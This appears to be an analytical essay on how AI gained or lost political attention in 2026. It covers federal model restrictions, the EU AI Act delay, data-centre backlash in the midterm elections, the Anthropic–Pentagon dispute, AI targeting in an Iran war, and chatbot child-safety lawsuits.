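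Still, the work of 2026 will probably be useful. Detailed bills may help a problem keep some of the attention it gained, as the agencies that Downs described did. If an accident creates another chance to legislate, members will have texts to start from, which they lacked when Congress first became interested in chatbots in 2023.

### Action with little public attention

Governments can act on issues with low public salience, such as advanced AI. In the summer of 2026, the federal government restricted some of the most advanced models, and several states already had laws on them.

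On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that it let them return on 1 July. The Next Web (2026) reported that in late June the government had still not explained why it was blocking one of the models, Fable 5.

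A president and his departments can act on several problems at once because they don't have to share time on a single legislative floor. The Commerce Department can review an AI model while the Defense Department fights a war. The executive branch can also act on an issue that voters don't rank highly if a few officials think it is urgent, and the Mythos announcement seems to have persuaded some officials that AI risk is.

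*Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry (2026)* found that, in 20 policy areas between 1973 and 2016, agencies with more expertise gained disproportionate access to the congressional agenda when attention to a subject suddenly surged. This happened only when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, as Republicans did in 2026. The study is about agencies' influence on Congress, so it can't explain an executive order, but it suggests that sudden attention favours officials who already know the subject.

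Executive action is easy to undo. The export controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and the reviews were voluntary. In September the president called the whole issue a hoax, but by December a White House body, the SI Force, was giving frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Companies can't be sure which position will hold next year. A statute would take longer to pass but would be much harder to reverse.

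State legislatures are stronger evidence against the claim, because they do pass statutes. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Voters in these states probably don't rank AI much higher than other Americans do, but their legislatures have separate agendas and don't deal with wars or federal spending. Democrats also controlled all three state governments, so proposals faced fewer opponents.

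Low public attention may sometimes help a proposal. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that precise measures do better out of public view. But it did not help in Congress, where a bill needs a leader to give up time for it and rival groups to accept it. Public pressure could persuade them to do so. Low public attention therefore makes a federal statute less likely without preventing other kinds of action, and it matters most where a proposal has determined opponents.

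### A delay in the European Union

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before the United States had any comparable law. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to sixteen months, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year.

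One reason was a shortage of time outside the European Parliament. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied with the Act, but the European bodies that write these standards had fallen behind. Some national governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Expert committees, like legislatures, can handle only so much work at once, and the Act gave them more than they could finish by the deadline.

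The Commission also had the competing aim of cutting the burden of regulation, which it made a priority after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind economically. Large European companies publicly asked for a pause in the AI Act, and the Trump administration criticised European technology rules. CSIS' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar change in international meetings on AI, whose focus moved from safety towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

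Economic worries led European officials to look at the AI Act again and see it as a cost, which is different from crowding AI out of their attention. The war in Ukraine took up much of European leaders' time in the same period, but it is a poor explanation for the proposal to delay the Act's duties, because a delay needs a new law. If the EU's institutions had been too busy to think about AI, the duties would have begun in August 2026.

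The proposal also made no changes to most of the rules closest to catastrophic risk. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

The effect of a crowded agenda depends on what happens if a legislature does nothing. The EU's AI rules were already law, so a war or budget crisis that took up legislators' time would have helped keep the rules on schedule. The United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier AI, so the same crisis would help opponents of such standards.

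## How electricity prices and data centres brought AI into the 2026 elections

AI became a campaign subject in 2026 because voters were already angry about the cost of living and candidates could blame data centres for part of that cost. This is an example of attachment, in which a larger issue draws attention to AI instead of displacing it. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres. Local voters opposed development almost everywhere they had the chance, but it is much less clear that the subject changed who won.

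### How one issue attaches to another

A smaller issue becomes attached to a larger one in three steps. First, the larger issue holds the public's attention. Then somebody points out a link between the two, which works best if people can see the link for themselves. Finally, politicians take up the link because it helps them make a case they were already making.

The model case is the hot summer of 1988, which *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) used to extend the public arenas model. In 1981, 38 per cent of American adults already said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). When pollsters described the problem, nearly two-thirds of people called it somewhat or very serious. But most would never have raised it themselves, and by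 1984 coverage was falling. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club gave it little attention because it didn't seem like a "back yard" issue that could mobilise people.

In 1988 extraordinary heat and drought worried Americans, and a few outspoken scientists used the occasion to make them fully aware of global warming. Ungar calls the result a social scare. He argues that the public is most likely to accept environmental claims, and to press politicians about them, when the claims "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". Some politicians were ready, including Al Gore, who had been promoting congressional hearings on global warming since the early 1980s.

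The link doesn't have to be scientifically strong, since one hot summer is weak evidence about the climate. The American Institute of Physics gives a similar example from the same decade. Activists connected global warming with the burning of tropical forests and made more progress on both issues, although the scientific connection was far from certain at the time.

The attention an issue gains from a more immediate concern can also fade. Ungar found that global warming lost its standing as a "celebrity" problem as people became less concerned about the heat and drought. He thought social scares could be important for future problems involving new technologies, which would include AI. Electricity bills may hold attention longer than a drought did, because households get a new one every month.

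### When attachment outweighs displacement

A worked illustration, with invented figures, shows when an issue gains more from attachment than it loses to displacement. Suppose AI holds a share s of the news. A crisis then takes a share c, and all other coverage shrinks in proportion, so AI's ordinary coverage falls to s(1 − c). If a fraction a of the crisis coverage also concerns AI, that adds ac. AI's new total is:

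s(1 − c) + ac

This differs from the old total by c(a − s), so AI gains only when it is more prominent in coverage of the crisis than it was in the news as a whole (a > s). The table shows what happens if AI starts with 4 per cent of the news and the crisis takes 30 per cent.

| Crisis coverage that concerns AI (a) | AI coverage outside the crisis | AI coverage within the crisis | AI's total share |
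|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 4% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.8% |

Whether AI gains or loses coverage depends on the share of crisis stories that mention it, and the size of the crisis affects only how much. The threshold is quite low, because an issue with 4 per cent of the news gains coverage if just one crisis story in twenty concerns it. But AI's ordinary coverage falls by 30 per cent in every row, and in the last row, where AI gains most, more than half of its coverage is about the crisis.

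The illustration assumes that editors cut everything else evenly, and they probably don't. They might keep business news about AI companies and drop a feature about AI research.

Similarly, if candidates spend most of their election advertising on the cost of living, AI gets little airtime unless those advertisements mention it. In 2026, many of them mentioned AI because of data centres.

### How opposition to data centres grew

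Data centres are warehouse-like buildings full of servers that run AI models and other online services. Opposition to them was already affecting elections in November 2025, when Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and races for the commission that regulates utilities in Georgia. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, suggested that data centres could become an unexpectedly important issue in 2026. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger had campaigned on high utility bills and on making data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Republican areas were resisting too. Fortune (2025) reported revolts in Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia, and residents often kept the buildings out.

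Opposition to data centres then grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. In those three months, developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion. About a dozen states considered pausing construction, and New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres.

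Public opinion turned just as fast, at least in Wisconsin. In November 2025, 47 per cent of voters there approved of data centre projects and 36 per cent disapproved. About ten months later, approval had fallen by more than half and disapproval had nearly doubled, according to *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward*, a commentary in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. The same firm ran both polls, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the change.

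By August 2026, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own community, according to a University of Massachusetts survey that its researchers describe in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Opposition was 76 per cent among Democrats, 67 per cent among independents and 52 per cent among Republicans. Electricity bills were only one of several reasons. When the researchers asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned environmental harm, such as water use, and 15 per cent mentioned noise and other effects on quality of life.

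Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8 per cent of opponents of data centres lived near one. In 1988 most Americans could feel the heat for themselves, whereas most opponents of data centres must have learned about them from the news, campaigns or other people. But nearly everyone pays for electricity, so a person hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre could still believe it was costing them money.

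### What data centres do to household bills

Data centres probably raise some households' electricity bills, but the figures quoted during the campaign don't show by how much. GZERO Media reports that American electricity prices rose 6.9 per cent in 2025 and that data centres accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the growth in demand. Data centres didn't necessarily cause 40 per cent of the price increase, because prices also depend on fuel costs and on what utilities spend on repairing and replacing old equipment, which can rise even if demand is flat.

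A data centre could raise its neighbours' electricity bills in two main ways. First, a utility may need new power lines and substations to serve it. Liberty Nation quotes Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School as saying that utilities build infrastructure and "then we all pay for it". Second, if demand grows faster than supply, the wholesale price of power rises for everyone in the same market.

A large new customer could also lower other people's bills, if it pays enough towards the fixed costs of the grid. The effect on a household therefore depends on how much its state's regulators make data centres pay. PBS News reported that by the autumn some states were trying to force data centres to pay for their own electricity supply. In other states, governors had halted a sales tax exemption for new projects.

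Tax breaks are easier to measure than effects on bills, and they gave candidates a second complaint. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the group Good Jobs First that puts the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres at close to $3.3 billion. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters connected this money with the closure of their schools. The link was almost ideal for an opposition candidate because it joined the cost of living to the complaint that the government was looking after rich companies.

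### How candidates used the issue

Campaign advertising followed public opinion within months. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) counted 42 different broadcast advertisements about data centres from January to June, then 55 in July and August. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR analysis in *Voters are fed up with data centers* (MPR News, 2026). *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) used AdImpact's data to put the general election total at $173 million by the end of October. Democrats had spent $140 million of this, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. AdImpact found no advertisement that made an overtly positive case for data centres.

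Smaller campaigns took up the subject too. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported in September that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres.

Most of these advertisements focused on issues other than AI. *The AI Election* (2026), a study by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, found advertisements about holding the industry to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. But a few candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself.

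Some campaign advertisements explicitly linked AI to rising prices. One in Texas opened with someone typing "Why is my electric bill going up?" into a chatbot (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A billboard for a Democratic House candidate in Minnesota read "We need lower prices, not data centers." In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti used the line "we're not for sale" against Representative Rob Bresnahan (Levy, 2026), and she went on to win.

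President Trump's defence of data centres gave Democrats a reason to attack them. He wrote in August that communities would refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". But he accepted that Republican candidates who opposed data centres did not have to follow his lead, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*.

Governors in both parties who had courted the industry changed their position during the campaign, and candidates in both parties attacked their opponents as too friendly to it. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes contests in four states:

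- In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called his state the epicentre of AI development. His Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, called it the "wild west of data centers". In August Abbott paused permits for new data centres until regulators could study their effects, as Waldman (2026), in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*, recounts. He also proposed ending tax incentives.
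- In Pennsylvania, the parties' roles were reversed. The Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025. After his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, accused him of rolling out the red carpet for developers, he issued an executive order with new rules for data centres.
- In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee privately warned AI companies that a defeat for Husted could weaken support for data centres nationwide. Husted sponsored a bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centres need, but it did not pass.
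- In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, attacked his opponent as "data center David Crowley".

Abbott and Husted lost, while Shapiro was re-elected. Tiffany lost too, although he was the one attacking data centres. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more in these races than what he said about data centres.

The parties disagreed more about data centres than about other AI questions, because data centres had been linked to electricity prices. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic). On data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

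### Spending by AI-funded political groups

The AI industry had put about $150 million into the elections by early 2026, and its opponents made the money an issue. The largest group was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but can't give them directly to candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), it announced about $100 million at its launch in August 2025. By early 2026 it had raised $125 million.

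Leading the Future planned to weaken candidates from either party who favoured regulating AI. GZERO Media compares the group with Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency committee that helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. It spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, pointed out that this let Bores present himself as the victim of a few AI oligarchs.

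Other candidates were attacked for having the industry's support. In North Carolina, an advertisement attacked Republican Laurie Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC. In South Carolina, Senator Darlene Graham received $4.5 million in AI money, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost a seat that few had expected a Republican to lose.

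*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, concluded that groups in favour of faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories. This doesn't show that the money backfired, because Republicans lost in so many places that some of the industry's candidates would have lost whoever funded them. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, also had an easier task, because few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, while most people already disliked data centres.

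### The local ballot measures

The clearest evidence of opposition comes from 41 local votes on data centres on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. The libertarian magazine Reason reported the day after the election that this side had won all but two, but Bonatesta's count for the election reference site Ballotpedia is later and lists the measures by type.

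Voters sided against data centres on 40 measures. They approved 27 that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that favoured development. The 27 included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Four of the defeated measures would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, so that companies could build there. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that covered other kinds of development as well as data centres.

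Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Voters had also favoured limits in all six of the local votes held earlier in the year.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Most of the places that voted were ones where a company wanted to build or residents had already organised against it, so we can't infer from the results how a typical American town would vote. Even so, it is remarkable that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 votes, particularly as some of those wins meant defeating measures that supporters of development wanted. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

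These voters were deciding only about data centres, so unlike voters choosing a senator, they didn't have to weigh the subject against healthcare or the president.

### Whether the backlash changed the election

By 6 November Democrats had won 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century (Aronoff, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, 2026). Democrats who campaigned against data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

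There were many other reasons for Democrats to win. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices for groceries, housing and healthcare; the Iran war and its effect on petrol prices; and the usual midterm losses for a president's party. The war may also have drawn attention to data centres, because higher petrol prices helped keep the cost of living at the centre of the campaign, and candidates were already blaming data centres for electricity bills.

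Reason nevertheless called the election "the data center election after all", and Chow thought voters' anger over data centres had helped shape key races. The University of Massachusetts researchers suggested only that ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to the Republicans' defeat.

Pollsters and campaign operatives were more doubtful. Brent Buchanan, the head of the polling firm Cygnal, said in a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, as Mills reported. Shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing poorly. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that voters felt the world was moving faster and out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing.

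Reason replies that the surveys understate the issue, because people who worry about data centres mostly worry about electricity prices and so would tell a pollster that their main concern was the cost of living. This is quite possible, and it is the survey result we should expect if concern about data centres has become attached to concern about prices. But the claim is hard to test, because every voter who was angry about prices then counts as possible evidence that data centres mattered.

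Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published its analysis (87 per cent) had records that favoured AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Newsweek didn't report the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If about 87 per cent of them also favoured AI, a member's record on AI made no difference to the risk of losing.

Data centres probably gave Democrats a vivid example of an argument that was already working. Before the campaign was fully under way, Daponte-Smith had predicted that AI would be "background music", amplifying anxiety about the economy without dominating the election. Voters did want action. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

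### Did the advertisements help?

One analysis cited by Reason seems to be evidence against the backlash. The commentator Dave Vorland posted on X the day after the election that Democrats who made data centres prominent in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't.

The magazine's explanation is that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because candidates in both parties had turned against them. This fits Texas and Pennsylvania, where the governors changed their positions, but it fits Ohio less well. Democrats spent nearly $28 million there on advertisements about data centres and Republicans spent nothing, so voters should have easily told the parties apart on the issue.

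A simpler explanation is that the candidates who advertised had harder races. More than half of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, three of which are regular swing states. Parties spend little on seats they expect to win easily. If Democrats ran these advertisements only in districts that usually vote Republican by five points, they would get a smaller share of the vote there than Democrats elsewhere, even if every advertisement won them votes. Candidates who were falling behind may also have been more willing to try a new subject.

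The comparison also can't measure a nationwide benefit, because candidates who ran ads about data centres and those who didn't would both have gained. National news covered the subject for months, so it could have helped even Democrats who never mentioned it.

Tech Oversight makes the opposite argument from the same advertising. Campaigns test messages with voters before spending heavily on them, so the group considers it significant that more than 130 Democratic campaigns reached the same conclusion. This is some evidence that the message tested well, but campaigns share consultants and copy each other, so they did not all reach that conclusion independently. A message that tests well may also change few votes once opponents respond to it.

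A fairer comparison would measure how far each Democrat's result differed from what past voting in the district would predict, and include only races that were about equally close beforehand. Television markets allow an even better test because they often cross district boundaries, so some people saw data-centre advertisements meant for voters in the next district. If Democrats did better among those people than among similar voters outside the market, the advertisements probably helped.

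## How war, immigration and child safety bring AI into the news

War, immigration and child safety, like electricity bills, brought AI to the attention of people who don't follow technology. In 2026 the Iran war and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic led to some of the most dramatic coverage of AI. Coverage of child safety was less dramatic, but the issue led to laws that both parties supported. AI was usually a minor part of disputes over immigration.

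### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never anticipated.

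Both sides made their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January and spoke to the *New York Times* in February. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

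Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. That evening OpenAI announced that it would take Anthropic's place at the Pentagon, and the same night American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026).

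Reporters were still following the story in mid-March, although a war had started within hours of its most dramatic turn. A war would normally push such a story out of the news. The coverage probably continued because the war raised the same question of what the military should do with AI.

It is less clear how many people noticed the dispute. The think tank ITIF commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Trump's post. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 12 per cent had heard a lot about the dispute and 56 per cent had heard little or nothing. Awareness must have grown after that. *Narrative Risk in the AI Era* (Sengupta, 2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app and that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent. But these are the actions of people who already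 used AI apps. The dispute had no visible effect on the answers to Gallup's monthly question.

Sengupta, an analyst at a public relations firm, found five main themes in the coverage: who controls the technology, ethical limits versus military usefulness, government retaliation, the rivalry with OpenAI, and "woke" versus "patriotic" AI. None of them is catastrophic risk, though the second comes closest because it includes whether AI is reliable enough to make lethal decisions. Sengupta gives no article counts, so readers can't tell which theme dominated.

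The principle behind the dispute had support in both parties. In the ITIF survey, 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Opinion on the company was far more partisan. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey from 8 to 12 March, found that 78 per cent of Democrats sided with Anthropic, compared with 14 per cent of Republicans. Among Republicans, 62 per cent sided with Hegseth.

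Trump's attack may have turned Republicans against the company. Just before it, those who knew about the dispute were fairly evenly divided, with 44 per cent calling a penalty necessary and 39 per cent calling it overreach. The wording of the poll questions also matters. Change Research named Hegseth in its question, while Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described the dispute in May without naming any politician, and respondents across party lines praised Anthropic's refusal. But the *Focus Poll* question mentioned "mass surveillance of Americans", which few people of either party would defend.

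### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government had at first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models once the military was using them, but later accepted that it could not. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

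On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the second law is broader, and that the majority held a supplier can be a risk under it without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority also worried that a model with too many constraints might shut down during an operation.

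Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, since it lists acts such as sabotage, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The war helped the government in court. In April the same judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a financial risk to one company against interference with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive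 in three major cases since 2018.

The judges were deciding how far the government can go in punishing a supplier that refuses its demands. Neither ruling settles when the military may use autonomous weapons or monitor Americans with AI. The most direct change to what the Pentagon may do with AI came from public pressure on OpenAI, which amended its contract to prohibit domestic surveillance.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

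The American military chose targets in Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) describes the system in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system then suggests which unit should attack, with what weapons and from which direction. After the strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

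Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so American forces apparently went to war using a model that the defense secretary had just called a security risk.

They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The White House counted more than 13,000 struck targets in the first 38 days.

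One of the buildings hit on the first day was a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Critics soon suspected that AI had played a part. Lawfare compares the attack with two earlier American mistakes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Neither had raised that suspicion. The school attack came days after the Anthropic dispute, when people were already arguing about AI in war. Albergotti (2026) also attributes the suspicion to this timing in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and adds that reports had linked Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

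AI's part in the attack is still uncertain. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base. Later reports described a larger role for AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. These accounts are compatible. The maps could have been out of date, the software could have recommended the school because of them, and an officer with a thousand targets to approve could have failed to check.

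The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, nearly nine months later. The delay has probably kept the subject in the news, since reporters cover each new leak, but it also leaves Congress without an official account to base new rules on. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would help prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

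The targeting debate is about human control, which is also central to catastrophic AI risk. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, pointed out that officers have so little time to review each target that it is hard to ensure they really decide what to strike. They could take back control by slowing down, whereas in the catastrophic case people would no longer be able to take it back.

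### AI policy during the war

The war made military AI prominent but made it harder to get the White House's attention for other AI policy. On 13 March David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged the United States to "declare victory and get out" (Singh, 2026, *White House AI czar says US should 'declare victory and get out'*). On his podcast, Sacks warned that Iran might destroy desalination plants that supply more than 100 million people, and that Israel might use a nuclear weapon.

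Trump told reporters that David Sacks hadn't spoken to him about the war. In *David Sacks’ big Iran warning gets big time ignored*, an article in The Verge, Nguyen (2026) remarked drily that AI was not the highest political priority in wartime. She argued that technology executives had won much from Trump through personal access but had little chance of changing his mind about Iran.

Her column is better evidence of Sacks's limited influence over the war than of how much time officials spent on AI. If the war pushed AI policy aside, it did so for a few months at most. By June the administration was reviewing new models and had made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of its models.

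National security was the reason for demanding fewer limits on Claude in February and for restricting Anthropic's models in June. The February demand concerned what the military could do with AI, and the June restrictions concerned who else could get it. People can therefore cite national security to argue for stricter rules on advanced AI or for no rules at all.

### Competition with China

Rivalry with China is the oldest security argument about AI in Washington, and it too has supported opposite policies. Officials and technology companies used it more often after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. The Trump administration titled its July AI plan *Winning the Race*. Trump justified his December order against state AI laws partly by arguing that American companies were in a race with adversaries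 and could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

The same rivalry is the main reason the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip there than before, in return for a share of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, while opponents think they help China catch up.

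In the ITIF survey, 55 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the United States. Seventy-one per cent of respondents wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them, but only 21 per cent wanted it to develop and deploy them.

Most people in this debate worry that the other side will get advanced AI first. A few see the race itself as the danger. One young man told Change Research that the race for general AI "feels like a nuclear arms race" that nobody would win. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk hold a similar view.

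### Immigration enforcement and skilled-worker visas

AI is part of two American disputes over immigration, one about how the government finds and deports people and the other about visas for skilled workers.

In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps officials choose people to deport and keep track of those who leave. ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a photo of their face. The State Department has used AI to search foreign students' social media posts for reasons to cancel their visas. Journalists and civil liberties groups drew public attention to most of this.

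One way to judge whether AI is the subject of a dispute is to ask whether people would still object without it. People who object to a deportation would object just as much if officials had found the person's address in paper files instead of using AI. When immigration officers shot and killed two Americans in Minneapolis in January 2026, people argued about the shootings and the officers' powers, and face recognition was at most a side issue. AI becomes the subject only in narrower cases, such as when an app wrongly identifies a citizen or software lets the government watch far more people than its staff could.

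This last concern overlaps with Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. In the ITIF survey, 70 per cent of people thought that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution, with almost no difference between the parties. But many voters who would reject surveillance of Americans may accept it in immigration enforcement, which is aimed mainly at foreigners.

The visa dispute has even less to do with AI itself. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born investor, as a senior adviser on AI. Right-wing activists attacked him for supporting skilled immigration, and Elon Musk defended the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. Companies argue that they need these engineers to stay ahead in AI, and their opponents reply that the same companies are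 laying off Americans. People made much the same arguments about software in the 1990s.

Immigration gets far more public attention than AI. AI is probably less prominent in immigration news than in news overall, so a month of immigration news is likely to reduce attention to AI. The immigration policies that followed dealt with deportations and visas and barely affected AI development.

### Chatbots and children

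Bereaved parents linked AI to child safety. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate that September. By then, reporters had also revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

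AI was clearly the subject here, because the complaint was about what the chatbots had written. The story also needed little explanation, and legislators already had terms and proposals from years of debating children's use of social media.

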